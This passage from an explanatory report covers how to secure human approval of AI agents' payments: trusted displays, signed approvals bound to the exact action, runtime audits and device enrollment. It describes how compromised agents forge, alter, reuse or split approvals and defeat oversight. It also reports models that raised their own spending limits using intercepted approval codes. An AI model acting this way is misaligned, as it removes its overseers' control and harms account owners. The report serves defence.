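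| Ledger wallet, purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countersign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(There are substitutes for some of these. A screen that the agent can't read allows approval by code, and a trusted keypad on which the controller enters the whole payment removes the need for a trusted display. None of the successful devices depends on a substitute.)

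Codes meet none of these criteria. The controller types an emailed or texted code into the agent's machine, and an agent with access to the inbox or messaging app can read it before then. An authenticator app, such as Google Authenticator, calculates its codes from a secret shared with the service. The agent may see that secret during set-up, when it appears as a QR code on the computer's screen. The codes are not tied to a particular payment, so each one works for any request made before it expires.

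The four rows below the codes each lack a single property, which makes them a good guide to what each property does.

A FIDO2 security key, such as a YubiKey, is a small device that connects to a computer or phone and signs when its owner touches it. Most models have no screen, so the owner has to rely on the computer to show what is being signed. If the agent controls the computer, it can display one payment and submit another for signature. The touch then proves only that somebody agreed to something. IBM promotes a system, built with Auth0 and the YubiKey's manufacturer, in which a manager receives a CIBA request for a 500,000-dollar transfer and taps a YubiKey to approve it. IBM claims that the tap provides "non-repudiation", proof that a specific person authorised the action. That is true only if the manager reads the request on a screen the agent doesn't control, which the YubiKey can't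 supply. The Wultra Talisman, which banks issue to their customers, is a FIDO2 key with its own screen and keypad. It displays the payment details that the service sent, and signs them after the customer enters a PIN on the device.

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that World's app, which people use to prove that they are human, has a trusted display. It has no trusted input, because people confirm by tapping the phone's screen, which software can also do. The app can also compare a live selfie with the owner's stored image, but the service receives no proof that it did. A draft specification would fix this by having the phone's secure hardware sign a record of whether the check took place.

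The Duo Mobile app shows the user a request and lets them approve it. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed it in its safest configuration, where the company requires a fingerprint or face scan and disables texted codes and other fallbacks. It still lacks attestation, so the company that requests approvals can't check that the key is in a genuine app on the controller's phone. A user enrols with an activation code that appears on the computer, and anyone who can read the code may be able to enrol their own key. Recent Android versions seem to send a certificate for the key, but Duo doesn't document whether it checks the certificate, and it sends the company only "allow" or "deny". If Duo makes the necessary checks, a company that trusts Duo would be well protected on Android.

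The assessment of Duo may be stricter than some companies need, because the table counts only what the service can verify remotely about a device. If IT staff enrol the controller's phone in person, on equipment that no agent can use, the agent has no opportunity to enrol a key in the phone's place. Breckenridge and colleagues accept an enrolment office as a possible trusted party but leave it out of their comparison. Enrolling in person wouldn't prove that the key stays in the phone afterwards, though, which matters if the company has doubts about the controller.

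### Controllers who hand over their approval

The two Ledger rows describe the same hardware. Ledger makes cryptocurrency wallets, which are small devices with their own screen and either buttons or a touchscreen. Most Ledger apps derive their keys from a recovery seed that the owner keeps, so the owner can still recover their money if the wallet breaks. Anyone with the seed can recreate the keys in ordinary software.

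An honest controller would keep the seed away from the agent, and the payment system could rely on the signatures. But a controller tired of requests could stop them by giving the agent the seed. The signatures would still be valid, and they wouldn't show whether the controller or the agent had made them. After a bad payment, the controller could also blame the agent, and nobody could disprove it. Breckenridge and colleagues call protection "weak" if it holds only if the human is honest.

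A purpose-built Ledger app could provide strong protection by signing with a key that never leaves the device. Ledger's existing apps don't do this, so that row describes what the hardware would allow. With strong protection, a signature is evidence that a person physically approved the payment on the device. The controller can still approve without reading, and can lend the device to a colleague unless it checks a fingerprint or face every time. The model excludes a controller who builds a machine to press the button, because few would go to the trouble and it would be hard to blame the agent afterwards.

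Weak protection is enough for a company that trusts its controller and worries only about the agent. If the company must show an auditor that a person made each decision, it needs strong protection.

### Countersign, and trust in the phone's manufacturer

Every method that gives strong protection requires a special device, except Countersign, a prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues wrote to show that an ordinary phone is enough. It consists of a server program, with a core of about 800 lines of code, and an app for Android and iPhone.

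At enrolment, the phone creates a key pair in its secure hardware and sends the public key to the service, with evidence from Google or Apple that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. When a payment needs approval, the app displays the request, the controller provides a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. Other software on the phone might be able to read that text, but this does no harm because the protection depends only on the agent being unable to forge the answer.

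The service can check more on Android than on an iPhone. Android's secure hardware refuses to use the key without a biometric check, and the key's certificate records that rule. Google also reports with each approval whether someone has modified the phone's system software, and the app stops other apps from drawing over the request. Apple certifies the app but not the condition of the operating system, so the service has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on its software). The iPhone keys that Apple certifies also can't require a face or fingerprint, so Countersign uses the certified key to sign a second key that can require one. The service then has to rely on the app's report that a biometric check protects the second key.

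Both versions depend on assurances from Google or Apple, and on those assurances being up to date. Android examines its system software when the phone starts, so an attacker who takes over the system after that can go unnoticed until the next restart. On an iPhone, a takeover at any point after enrolment can go unnoticed. An outage at Google or Apple would also prevent new enrolments, and the prototype has no procedure for replacing a lost key. Breckenridge and colleagues base their "strong" rating on an analysis of the phones' security features, not on attempts by outsiders to break the app.

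The display is the hardest part to secure, because Countersign's screen is only as trustworthy as the operating system that draws it. Android's Protected Confirmation feature used secure hardware to draw the request and sign a record of what it had drawn, so a compromised operating system could not change the payee on that screen. Few developers adopted the feature, it was expensive to maintain, and Android has deprecated it.

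## Tying the approval to the exact action

A phone outside the agent's reach protects the controller's answer from tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the controller sees the exact payment being approved. If the phone displays a description that the agent wrote, the payment system can receive a genuine approval from a controller who never saw the account number. Kodathala and colleagues call such a display a "narrated card".

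Many push apps have a related weakness. Breckenridge and colleagues found that apps such as Duo Mobile, Microsoft Authenticator and Okta Verify tie an approval to an identifier the service picks, not to the message the person reads. The service can match the identifier to a request, but the phone's answer isn't evidence that anyone saw the amount of 48,000 euros or the particular account.

Binding alone wouldn't make the narrated card safer, because the controller's approval would be valid for exactly one payment, but that payment would still go to the fraudster. The controller also needs a trusted display that shows which payment they are approving.

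### From the tool call to the payment

Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), which combines the two, as a reference system for their experiments. They don't claim its components are new. The main one is a gateway, a server on a separate machine that holds the payment credentials. The agent has only a session token for submitting requests to the gateway.

The gateway first puts the tool call in a standard form, because the same payment can be written in many ways, such as with the fields in a different order or the amount as "48000" instead of "48,000.00". The standard form lists the tool, every argument with its type, all recipients, the person the agent is acting for, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. It leaves out the agent's explanation. The gateway refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't include, and it allows only one amount and one currency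 per call.

Next it computes a fingerprint of the form:

h = SHA-256(standard form of the call)

Everyone who checks h must follow the same formatting rules. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also binds approvals to a fingerprint, writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different fingerprint in a checking program written in another programming language. This mismatch is safe because the check fails and nothing runs, but it would block legitimate payments.

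The gateway then applies its policy to determine whether the call may run, must be refused, or needs approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores the form and gives the agent only a reference number. It sends the approval page directly to the controller's phone and draws the card on that page from the stored form. The title lists every recipient, and a warning appears if the company has never paid one of them. Normally invisible characters appear as visible markers. Field names chosen by the agent stay in their own section so that they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box marked untrusted.

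If the controller agrees, the phone signs with a passkey, a private key that it uses only after a check such as a fingerprint. Websites normally use passkeys for logins. The site sends a random "challenge" and the phone signs it. ASU replaces the random challenge with one calculated from the payment:

c = SHA-256(label, h, reference number, nonce, grant)

The label identifies this version of the scheme, and the nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once. If the controller has ticked "allow similar", the last field holds the fingerprint of a limited standing permission; otherwise it is empty. An ordinary passkey can therefore sign a specific payment without any change to the phone.

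The gateway checks the signature against the public key the phone enrolled earlier. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and makes the stored payment. If the agent sends the details again and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway reports a mismatch and doesn't pay. A second attempt with the same reference number also fails.

The last two rules are easy to leave out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system whose first version compared only the agent's stated intent with the approval, so an action changed after approval could still run. Checking the exact data about to execute fixed this. A later version accepted the same approval more than once and blocked only 77.8% of attacks in testing. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

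This takes little computing time. On a laptop, ASU's gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that requires approval and 3.4 to verify a signature, excluding network delay and the controller's reading time.

### Changing the account number

Suppose the supplier's real account ends in 2046 and the account in the fraudulent email ends in 7713.

If the controller approves a payment to 2046 and something later changes the account to 7713, the standard form changes too. Its fingerprint no longer matches the one the controller signed, even though the payee's name, the amount and the invoice reference are the same. The gateway would need a new approval, and the card for that approval would show 7713.

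If the agent proposes 7713 from the start, the card shows 7713 with a warning that the account is new. The controller can then notice the problem even if the agent's explanation omits it. But a controller who believes the email may approve anyway, and binding will ensure that the money goes to 7713.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a commercial design from their company, ChainIT, that repeats the check just before the payment instruction goes to the bank. The software that sends the instruction recomputes the fingerprint from it and compares the result with the approved one. This catches cases where two operators in an accounts department both approve a payment on screen but the file sent to the bank contains something else. If approval requires a quorum, every operator must approve the same fingerprint. One click on a batch of invoices doesn't count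 unless it is tied to each payment in the batch.

The display has to show the same fields that the binding covers. Kodathala and colleagues failed in every attempt to get around the binding in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by agents. But AP2's sample approval card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the payee's identifier, so two different payees can look identical on the card. A card for the 48,000-euro payment would have the same flaw if it showed the supplier's name but not the account.

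Binding approval to each action separately also doesn't show what several actions add up to. A company that requires approval only above a threshold may let through a series of smaller payments that it would have stopped as a single payment. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting payments this way succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when the gateway limited the number and total value of actions within ten minutes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the approver the combined consequence of the pending action and the earlier ones. Its review screen was associated with fewer unsafe approvals than a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference.

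### The European rule for payments

European payment law required a form of binding before AI agents needed it. The EU's rules on strong customer authentication require payment providers to check a payer with at least two independent factors. Article 5 of the technical standards that the European Commission issued in 2018 adds "dynamic linking". As Kodathala and colleagues summarise it, the payer must see the amount and the payee while authenticating, the authentication code must be linked to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. A customer's code for paying 48,000 euros to one supplier therefore cannot be used to pay another.

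The duty falls on payment providers. It doesn't cover a company's internal approvals, or an agent that deletes files or sends email, so for agents it is mostly a model to copy. It is also narrower than ASU, which binds every argument. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display that showed only payee and amount, while the gateway still bound every argument. A simulated approver who overlooks some differences let through 20% of attacks with that display and 6% with the full card. For emails, the shorter display left out the subject, the body and any extra recipient.

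The 2018 standards supplement the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which the EU is replacing. The Council adopted its positions on a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation (PSR) on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). In November 2026 the European Parliament had not yet adopted them. Its plenary vote was provisionally scheduled for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force, between November 2028 and January 2029 if the EU publishes it in the first quarter of 2027.

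Article 5 should therefore remain in force for now. According to PwC Legal (2026), strong customer authentication will move into the regulation, and most of the new technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force. A company designing approvals today can rely on the principle but shouldn't assume the detailed wording will stay the same.

The same package includes a safeguard that is more useful against the fraudulent email. Since October 2025, euro-area providers have had to offer to check the payee's name against the account on euro transfers, and The Paypers reports that the regulation will extend this check to all credit transfers. The check may reveal that 7713 belongs to a stranger, whereas dynamic linking only ensures that the payment goes to 7713.

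### What Rich Authorization Requests add to CIBA

CIBA, the protocol that sends an approval request to the controller's phone, builds on OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access through tokens. An ordinary OAuth request names a permission in a word or two, such as "payments". Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a 2023 extension, lets the request include structured details, such as the payee, account and amount. The login service Auth0 uses RAR to build its prompt from separate fields rather than from a sentence the agent wrote.

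The login service can also attach the details to the token, so that a token for 48,000 euros to 2046 differs from general permission to make payments.

Kodathala and colleagues identify two remaining gaps. First, the payment details still come from the backend, so an agent that controls the backend can submit one payment for approval and then try to use the token for another. The payment system will detect the switch only if it compares the payment with the token's details. Second, the token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. It isn't the controller's signature over the payment, so in a later dispute the company has to rely on the login service's records of what the controller approved.

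To close the first gap, software outside the agent should produce the details from the actual tool call, and the payment system should refuse any payment that doesn't match them. To close the second, the controller's device has to sign the details.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers often start with the approval feature built into their agent runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They probed nine, replacing the language model with a stand-in so that the model's behaviour couldn't affect the results, and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. The audit has twelve rows because two of the runtimes have two approval features each.

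The binding test checked who could change an action after its approval. The approver may legitimately edit it. A runtime passed if neither people who could resume the paused run nor people who could write to the database where it was saved could change the action's arguments. It was rated partial if only people with write access to the database could change them, and it failed if both groups could. The researchers could measure this in eight of the twelve rows.

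| Runtime | What happens to the approved action | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ | Pass |
| AutoGen, code approval | Runs exactly the code that was approved | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | Keeps the arguments on the server | Pass |
| Google ADK | Rejects mismatched confirmations, but a change to the saved session gets through | Partial |
| LangGraph | Runs whatever arguments the saved run contains on resuming | Fail |
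| Agno | Runs whatever arguments the saved run contains on resuming | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | Takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies | Fail |
| CrewAI, pre-tool hook | Lets a later piece of code alter what an earlier one approved | Fail (low severity) |

In all of these failures, nothing tied the approval to the call's arguments. Kodathala and colleagues recommend binding the approval to a fingerprint of every argument and running the stored call. An earlier public report had listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but they reproduced the problem in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested. A company that had upgraded past 3.0.9 might have wrongly thought it was safe.

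Some approvals could also be used more than once. In five rows, the runtime accepted an approval only once per run, but restoring an earlier saved state made it valid again because the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own. Based on the researchers' reading of the code, none of the runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

Passing the binding test doesn't make an approval trustworthy in other respects. The OpenAI Agents SDK passes, but its approval still arrives as a signal from software on the agent's host, which is the weakness Breckenridge and colleagues describe. Kodathala and colleagues treat this as a built-in failure of in-process approvals and leave it out of their counts. The MCP Python SDK, which connects agents to tools under the Model Context Protocol, passes because the arguments never leave the server. Yet its approval form shows whatever text the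 server supplies. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests, and both ran after the user accepted. (The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode.)

The audit covers each runtime's documented defaults, and a careful developer can add much of what those defaults lack. It doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary.

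### What the trusted display changed

In simulated attacks where an approval covered a session rather than a specific action, a compromised agent always managed to change the arguments, reuse the approval or extend it to a new recipient. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU, which binds each approval to a specific action, in tests with a simulated approver who overlooks some differences. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the gateway runs only what it stored.

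Whether the approver recognises a bad request is less predictable. To study this, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks and planted malicious instructions. They formed 609 pairs, each with a user task and an attacker goal, and replayed the tool calls through the gateway. In the false-description test, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action.

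The approvers were all programs, with different habits. One compared the whole display with the action that the user's task implied. When it saw the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded, and when it saw the trusted card, 3% did. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone, such as fetching a web page. These rates are quite uncertain (42% to 65% for the description, 0% to 11% for the card) because the 609 pairs draw on only 26 different malicious tasks. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this approver is better than any person, since it knows exactly what the card should show.

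Another simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it was on screen. The trusted card didn't help this approver, because ASU's card still includes the agent's explanation. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either display, but only 5% of the time when the explanation was removed. A cautious company could leave out the explanation, though the controller would then lose context that is often true and useful.

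### Language models as approvers

Some products already send approval requests to a second language model, so Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers. They gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model judged every request from the agent's description alone, from the trusted card with the explanation, and from the card without the explanation. The models made 6,120 decisions in all.

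The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the description and 98% when they read the card with the explanation. The best model caught 52% from the description, and the worst caught 90% from the card. In one example, an agent sent a report to the user's boss, as asked, but also copied it to an address that the agent didn't mention. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description and refused it when they read the card. The description contained no clue to the extra recipient, so a more capable model reading the same text could hardly have done better.

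The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals came from placeholders, such as "<report placeholder>", that the researchers had used for the contents of messages and that only the card displayed. Of 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and a model may reasonably object to sending one in place of a report. Without those cases the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the improvement on harmful requests, because the models would still have caught 92% of those even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

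The explanation hardly affected these models, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent. Removing it from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models did somewhat worse when an attacker had substituted a plausible value in plain view, catching 88% of those requests. That case matters for the invoice, because even if the card displays 7713 clearly, an approver with no record of the supplier's old account has little reason to object. These results describe software reviewers and don't show how the controller would perform.

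### The same card without a phone

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version without a second device or a signature, in which trusted software on the agent's own host drew the trusted card and asked for confirmation. The phone and the host confirmation had the same attack success rate in 137 of the 140 combinations of 28 attack scenarios and five kinds of simulated approver. They also matched in every AgentDojo comparison.

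The three exceptions had nothing to do with the phone. ASU offered the "allow similar" option and the host version didn't. For an approver who overlooks some differences, the option cut the success of one attack from 20% to zero. For an approver who often approves without reading, it raised it from 30% to 70%, since one careless yes also covered later actions. (Limits on flooding the approver with requests worked equally well in both versions.)

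In these tests, the benefits came from binding and from the trusted card, and the company could have had both without buying or enrolling phones. A phone that showed the agent's own description did worse than a trusted card on the laptop, which is evidence against assuming that a phone makes approvals safer in general.

However, the experiments couldn't have found the phone's main advantage, because the attacker controlled the agent but never the software that drew the card on the host. Both displays were accurate, so the two were bound to perform alike. An agent that took over the host could show the controller 2046 while requesting 7713, or press the confirm button itself. No trial included that situation, so the 137 matching results don't measure how much a second device helps once the host's display is compromised.

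The argument for the phone in that situation rests on proofs such as Theorem 4 of Breckenridge and colleagues, who also cite cases of agents escaping their restrictions through misconfigured software. Neither paper estimates how often an agent would gain control of an approval screen. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worth its cost if the host may be compromised or the company will later have to show an approval to someone else. A company that keeps the agent in a tightly restricted environment and needs no signed record has less reason to buy one.

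### Why one paper accepts a passkey and the other rejects security keys

Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree about very similar cryptography. Kodathala and colleagues accept an approval signed by a passkey on the controller's phone. Breckenridge and colleagues reject a FIDO2 security key without a screen, even though it also signs a challenge after a deliberate touch.

Neither a passkey nor a screenless security key displays the challenge it signs, so the controller has to rely on a web page or app to show what is being signed. Both papers note this but make different assumptions about the page.

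In ASU, the page comes from the gateway and appears on a phone, and Kodathala and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent controls neither. Using Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs, they prove that the controller approved any payment that runs, provided the page correctly shows the payment to be signed. The proof also assumes that the controller decides from the card rather than the agent's explanation, and that only the phone's owner can enrol its first key. When they drop the assumption about the page, Tamarin finds the expected failure: the page shows one payment and obtains a signature for another. The signature then proves that the controller's key signed the second payment, but not that the controller saw it.

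Breckenridge and colleagues consider a security key connected to the agent's machine. In that setup the agent controls the page, so the assumption fails from the start. Kodathala and colleagues would agree, since they write that a passkey on the agent's own host gives no independence.

They differ over how much the service has to verify. Breckenridge and colleagues treat even an accurate screen as untrusted if the service receives no proof that it is accurate. ASU's web page would probably fail this standard, because a valid passkey signature doesn't show what the phone displayed. Countersign meets the standard through its assurances from Google or Apple, and the Wultra Talisman meets it because the challenge contains the payment details that the token displays.

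A company that runs its own gateway can reasonably assume that the page shows the real action, since a false page would mean that its own server had been taken over. That assumption is harder to accept when a bank's customer denies having approved 48,000 euros. The bank supplied the page, so the customer can argue that it showed a different account, and the passkey's signature can't disprove this.

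## How a compromised account defeats the separation

When the controller's phone signs a payment, the payment system checks the signature against a key it has on file for the controller. Someone who can add a key to the controller's record can approve payments with their own phone, and the signatures will be valid.

Two safeguards often fail to stay separate because a single login can reach both. Kodathala and colleagues offer a usable test, that obtaining one factor should give an attacker no advantage in obtaining the other. Suppose the controller's company login opens both the chat workspace and a self-service page for registering phones. The company counts a click in the workspace and a confirmation on the phone as two safeguards, but anyone with the login can register another phone and provide both.

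An agent can easily check a suspicion through the wrong account. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked agents to find their weaknesses. Two agents rightly distrusted a manipulative email, then asked their owner to confirm his identity through his Discord account, which might itself have been compromised. They needed a way to reach him that didn't depend on that account.

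### Logins that reach both channels

A mailbox is an obvious shared dependency because it receives approval codes, password resets and warnings about new devices. When Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten models access to the mailbox that received a digital wallet's approval codes, nine raised their own spending limit in at least one run. Circle, the wallet's provider, now tells owners in its *Quickstart* to enter the codes themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account.

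Breckenridge and colleagues consider the warning sensible but object that it leaves owners to maintain the separation. An agent that has only a browser may still reach the mailbox if the browser is logged in to it. Sending the request to an enrolled device is more reliable because the agent can't produce the device's answer, even if it can read the mailbox.

Many companies also use an identity provider, a service where employees sign in once to reach all their applications. If the chat workspace and the approval app both rely on it to identify the controller, anyone who can sign in there as the controller can use both. This is a particular concern with CIBA, because the same login service identifies the person, contacts the phone and issues the token. The remedy is to verify who is answering with the phone's own key, and to keep the list of accepted keys where an ordinary login can't change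 it. The company then has to maintain two lists and remember to remove departing employees from both.

A phone and a laptop can also stop being separate when their owner signs in to the same cloud account on both, because the account may copy messages, passwords and sometimes passkeys between them. If the controller's passkey is also on the laptop where the agent runs, it no longer gives any independence from the agent. A key that can't be exported from the phone's hardware solves this, provided that messages and notifications don't appear on the laptop either. A separate work phone makes both conditions easier to meet, but a key that can't be copied is lost if the phone is lost.

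### One person with two votes, and one yes used many times

Sometimes the shared dependency is a person. A controller with two logins and two phones might appear on the operator list twice and satisfy a two-person rule alone. A thief who takes over whatever the controller uses for both logins could do the same. Schrock's quorum rule can't detect this, so whoever enrols operators has to check each one against staff records. Holiday cover is a likely time for this to go wrong, for instance if the finance director lends the treasurer her phone instead of naming a deputy.

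The reverse problem arises when one account has several devices. Breckenridge and colleagues describe how World ID, the system behind World's app, lets owners add authenticators by approving them with an existing one. Proofs from all of them verify identically, so a service that checks only the proof can't tell which authenticator produced it. An owner tired of approval requests could add an authenticator that the agent controls. A service that needs a person's decision should identify the device behind each approval and accept only devices it enrolled for that purpose.

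An "allow similar" permission makes later actions depend on an earlier approval. Suppose that at 10 a.m. the controller allows similar payments, and at noon someone takes over the agent's session. Any payment that fits the permission will then run without anyone reviewing it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require later actions to match every argument the person approved, except for fields that the signed permission leaves open within a stated limit. The permission also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time.

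A standing permission for supplier invoices might let the amount vary up to a ceiling but keep the payee and the account fixed. A request to pay the new account ending in 7713 would then need its own approval. The company should also cancel standing permissions whenever it suspects an account is compromised or replaces a device, since the approval behind them may not have come from the right person. Narrow permissions mean more interruptions, which "allow similar" was supposed to prevent.

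### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves tried to steal nearly a billion dollars from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the payment instructions over Swift, the messaging network that connects banks and securities firms. No AI agent was involved, but the theft shows that attackers with valid operator credentials can get past payment controls.

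The controls allowed only authorised operators to create and approve messages. That spring, Swift warned customers that attackers in several recent cases had obtained valid credentials for these operators and impersonated them, according to Reuters' *SWIFT warns customers of multiple cyber fraud cases*. It is unclear from Swift's wording whether one person could both create and approve messages at any particular bank. But even a strict maker-checker rule would have checked only that the two accounts were different, so an attacker who held both the maker's and the checker's accounts could satisfy it.

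According to Fortune (2016), a confidential interim report found that attackers had taken control of Bangladesh Bank's network and stolen its credentials for sending Swift messages. Any safeguards that depended on operators' accounts in that network could therefore fail together. The attackers gave the approvals in the operators' names, whereas Bybit's signers approved a transfer themselves, based on a false display.

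ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* reports that five of the 35 payment instructions went through, for a total of 101 million dollars. The money went to the Philippines and Sri Lanka. The usual loss figure of 81 million dollars covers only the part that reached the Philippines.

The other 30 instructions failed because the New York Fed became suspicious and refused them, according to CU Times' *Hackers Steal $81 Million From New York Fed* (2016). Bangladesh Bank's credentials did not let the thieves approve payments on the Fed's behalf. But the Fed still let five payments through, so its independent check was a poor substitute for sound approvals at Bangladesh Bank.

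After the theft, Swift reminded its members of earlier security recommendations and released a software update. Finextra's *Swift confirms multiple cases of fraudulent message traffic* reported that the update blocked the malware used in the theft. In May 2016, after a second case that reportedly involved Tien Phong, a bank in Vietnam, Swift told customers that the theft was part of a wider campaign against banks. Bangladeshi officials blamed Swift for weaknesses at the central bank. Swift (2016) called the accusations baseless and denied responsibility for any of the issues the officials raised.

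These early measures left the main weakness in place, because a patch that blocks known malware can't distinguish a stolen operator account from one that its owner is using. For that, the payment system has to require something that stolen credentials can't supply, such as a signature from a device that nobody can operate from the bank's network.

### Who may add a phone

A company that adopts such devices has to protect the procedure for adding them. NIST's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, written for an earlier revision of the identity guidelines, treats adding an authenticator as somewhat more sensitive than an ordinary login. An attacker who adds an authenticator unnoticed may have access to the account from then on.

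The current guidelines grade logins by authenticator assurance level (AAL). A password alone can meet AAL1, AAL2 requires two factors, and AAL3 also requires a key that can't leave its hardware. To add an authenticator, the owner must log in at this level:

level required = min(highest level the account can reach now, highest level at which the new device will be used)

A controller who already has an AAL2 phone must authenticate at level min(2, 2) = 2 to add another, so a stolen password isn't enough. A controller who has only a password needs just level min(1, 2) = 1 to add a first phone. A thief with the password could therefore enrol their own phone, and the account would look better protected than before.

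Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, criticises the rule for this reason and proposes three alternatives. The owner could log in at the new device's level or higher. The service could record the device at the level of the login that added it, even if the device supports a higher one. Or the service could check the person's identity again.

The first alternative doesn't work for someone who doesn't yet have a strong device to log in with. The second is safe but of little use for approvals, since a phone that counts as no better than a password shouldn't be enough to release 48,000 euros. So an operator's first phone needs the identity check. For later phones, NIST's rule works reasonably well if the existing device is strong enough. But an account at AAL2 can still gain an AAL3 device through an AAL2 login, so Sakimura's objection applies to more than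 passwords.

Closed enrolment requires an identity check for every approving device. A named member of staff meets the operator, checks their identity and registers their phone on equipment that no agent can use. Operators can't register phones from a self-service page. Kodathala and colleagues list "enrollment squatting" among their attacks on approvals. Such attacks exploit the lack of a verified link between the person and the first key, and closed enrolment provides that link.

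Breckenridge and colleagues suggest two other ways to make that link. The company can enrol the phone from a session that began before an agent could have controlled the computer, or the phone can collect a biometric that the service compares with one it already has. Both avoid a trip to the office, but the first requires the company to be certain when the computer was last safe, and the second requires it to hold biometric data.

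The drawbacks of closed enrolment are mostly staff time and delay. They are minor for a company with three operators in one building, but a company with operators in twelve countries needs trusted staff in each, or has to set up phones in advance, courier them and confirm who received them.

### A delay, and a notice that someone will see

Even careful enrolment can fail, so the company needs a chance to notice when it does. NIST requires services to notify the account owner whenever someone adds an authenticator, by a route independent of the one used to add it. The notice must explain how to object. Services must support at least two addresses for these notices and normally send them to every address except postal ones.

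Sakimura grants that this partly solves the problem. The weakness is that the notice arrives at the same moment the new phone gains its authority, so an attacker could approve a payment before the controller can read the notice and act on it.

Banks in Singapore have combined the notice with a delay. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster the security of digital banking* sets out measures that the banks agreed in consultation with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank. Banks wait at least 12 hours before activating a new soft token, the phone software a customer uses to prove their identity. When someone asks to change a customer's phone number or email address, the bank sends a notice to the existing one. Changes to key account details may also have a cooling-off period.

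These measures protect retail customers, but a company can apply the same idea to its operators. Before a new phone or a new operator can approve actions, the system notifies the person's existing devices and the other operators, then waits. Anyone notified can stop the change. The system notifies colleagues because the controller may be on a flight, on holiday, or asleep for most of a 12-hour wait. At least one notice must also go somewhere that no agent can read or delete messages, because an agent that tidies the controller's inbox might file the warning away without any bad intent.

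A delay on a new device is much less disruptive than a delay on every payment. Banks in Singapore may also hold some transactions for 24 hours when an account is emptying quickly, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025). The association advised customers to expect delays to legitimate payments too, and to plan urgent ones, such as share purchases, in advance. If a company delays only changes to operators and devices, ordinary invoices proceed as usual. An operator who keeps the old phone until the new one works may lose no time, but one whose only phone has just broken would have to wait.

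### Getting back in after losing a phone

Account recovery is for people who have lost the devices they use to prove their identity, so it has to work without the usual proof. If it accepts much weaker proof, an attacker will find it easier to recover the controller's account than to obtain the controller's approval.

NIST recognises recovery codes that the owner prints and keeps, codes sent to an address on file, and codes sent to a trusted associate. To recover an AAL2 account, the owner needs two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a single factor that still works, such as a password. The owner can instead repeat the identity check.

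NIST bans email for out-of-band authentication but accepts emailed recovery codes, which can stay valid for 24 hours. An emailed code and a password are therefore enough to recover an AAL2 account. That may be acceptable for an ordinary login, but an agent that manages the mailbox and has access to stored passwords can obtain both. An AAL3 account has the same recovery options unless the organisation originally checked the owner's identity on site at the strictest level, in which case the owner must pass a biometric comparison to recover the account.

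NIST anticipates part of this by requiring the service to also send the notice by post if the recovery code went to the only other address on file for notices. A letter is hard for an agent to intercept, but it may arrive several days after the money has been transferred.

Approval apps also have weak recovery methods. Breckenridge and colleagues note that push apps often fall back on texted codes or let people enrol again from a backup. They accept these fallbacks for logins, where the owner is trustworthy and needs to regain access, but not for approvals that must withstand an agent. In their strong designs, the owner can't copy the key, so replacing a lost one requires something like enrolling again.

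A company is safer if recovery goes through a second person. The controller reports the broken phone, and a manager who knows the controller confirms the report in person or by calling a number already on file. IT enrols a replacement only after that confirmation, with the usual notice and delay. The second person should not be the other operator in a two-person quorum. If the finance director were that operator and dishonest, she could vouch for a "replacement" phone, keep it herself, and hold both votes.

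### Whether strict recovery locks out the owner

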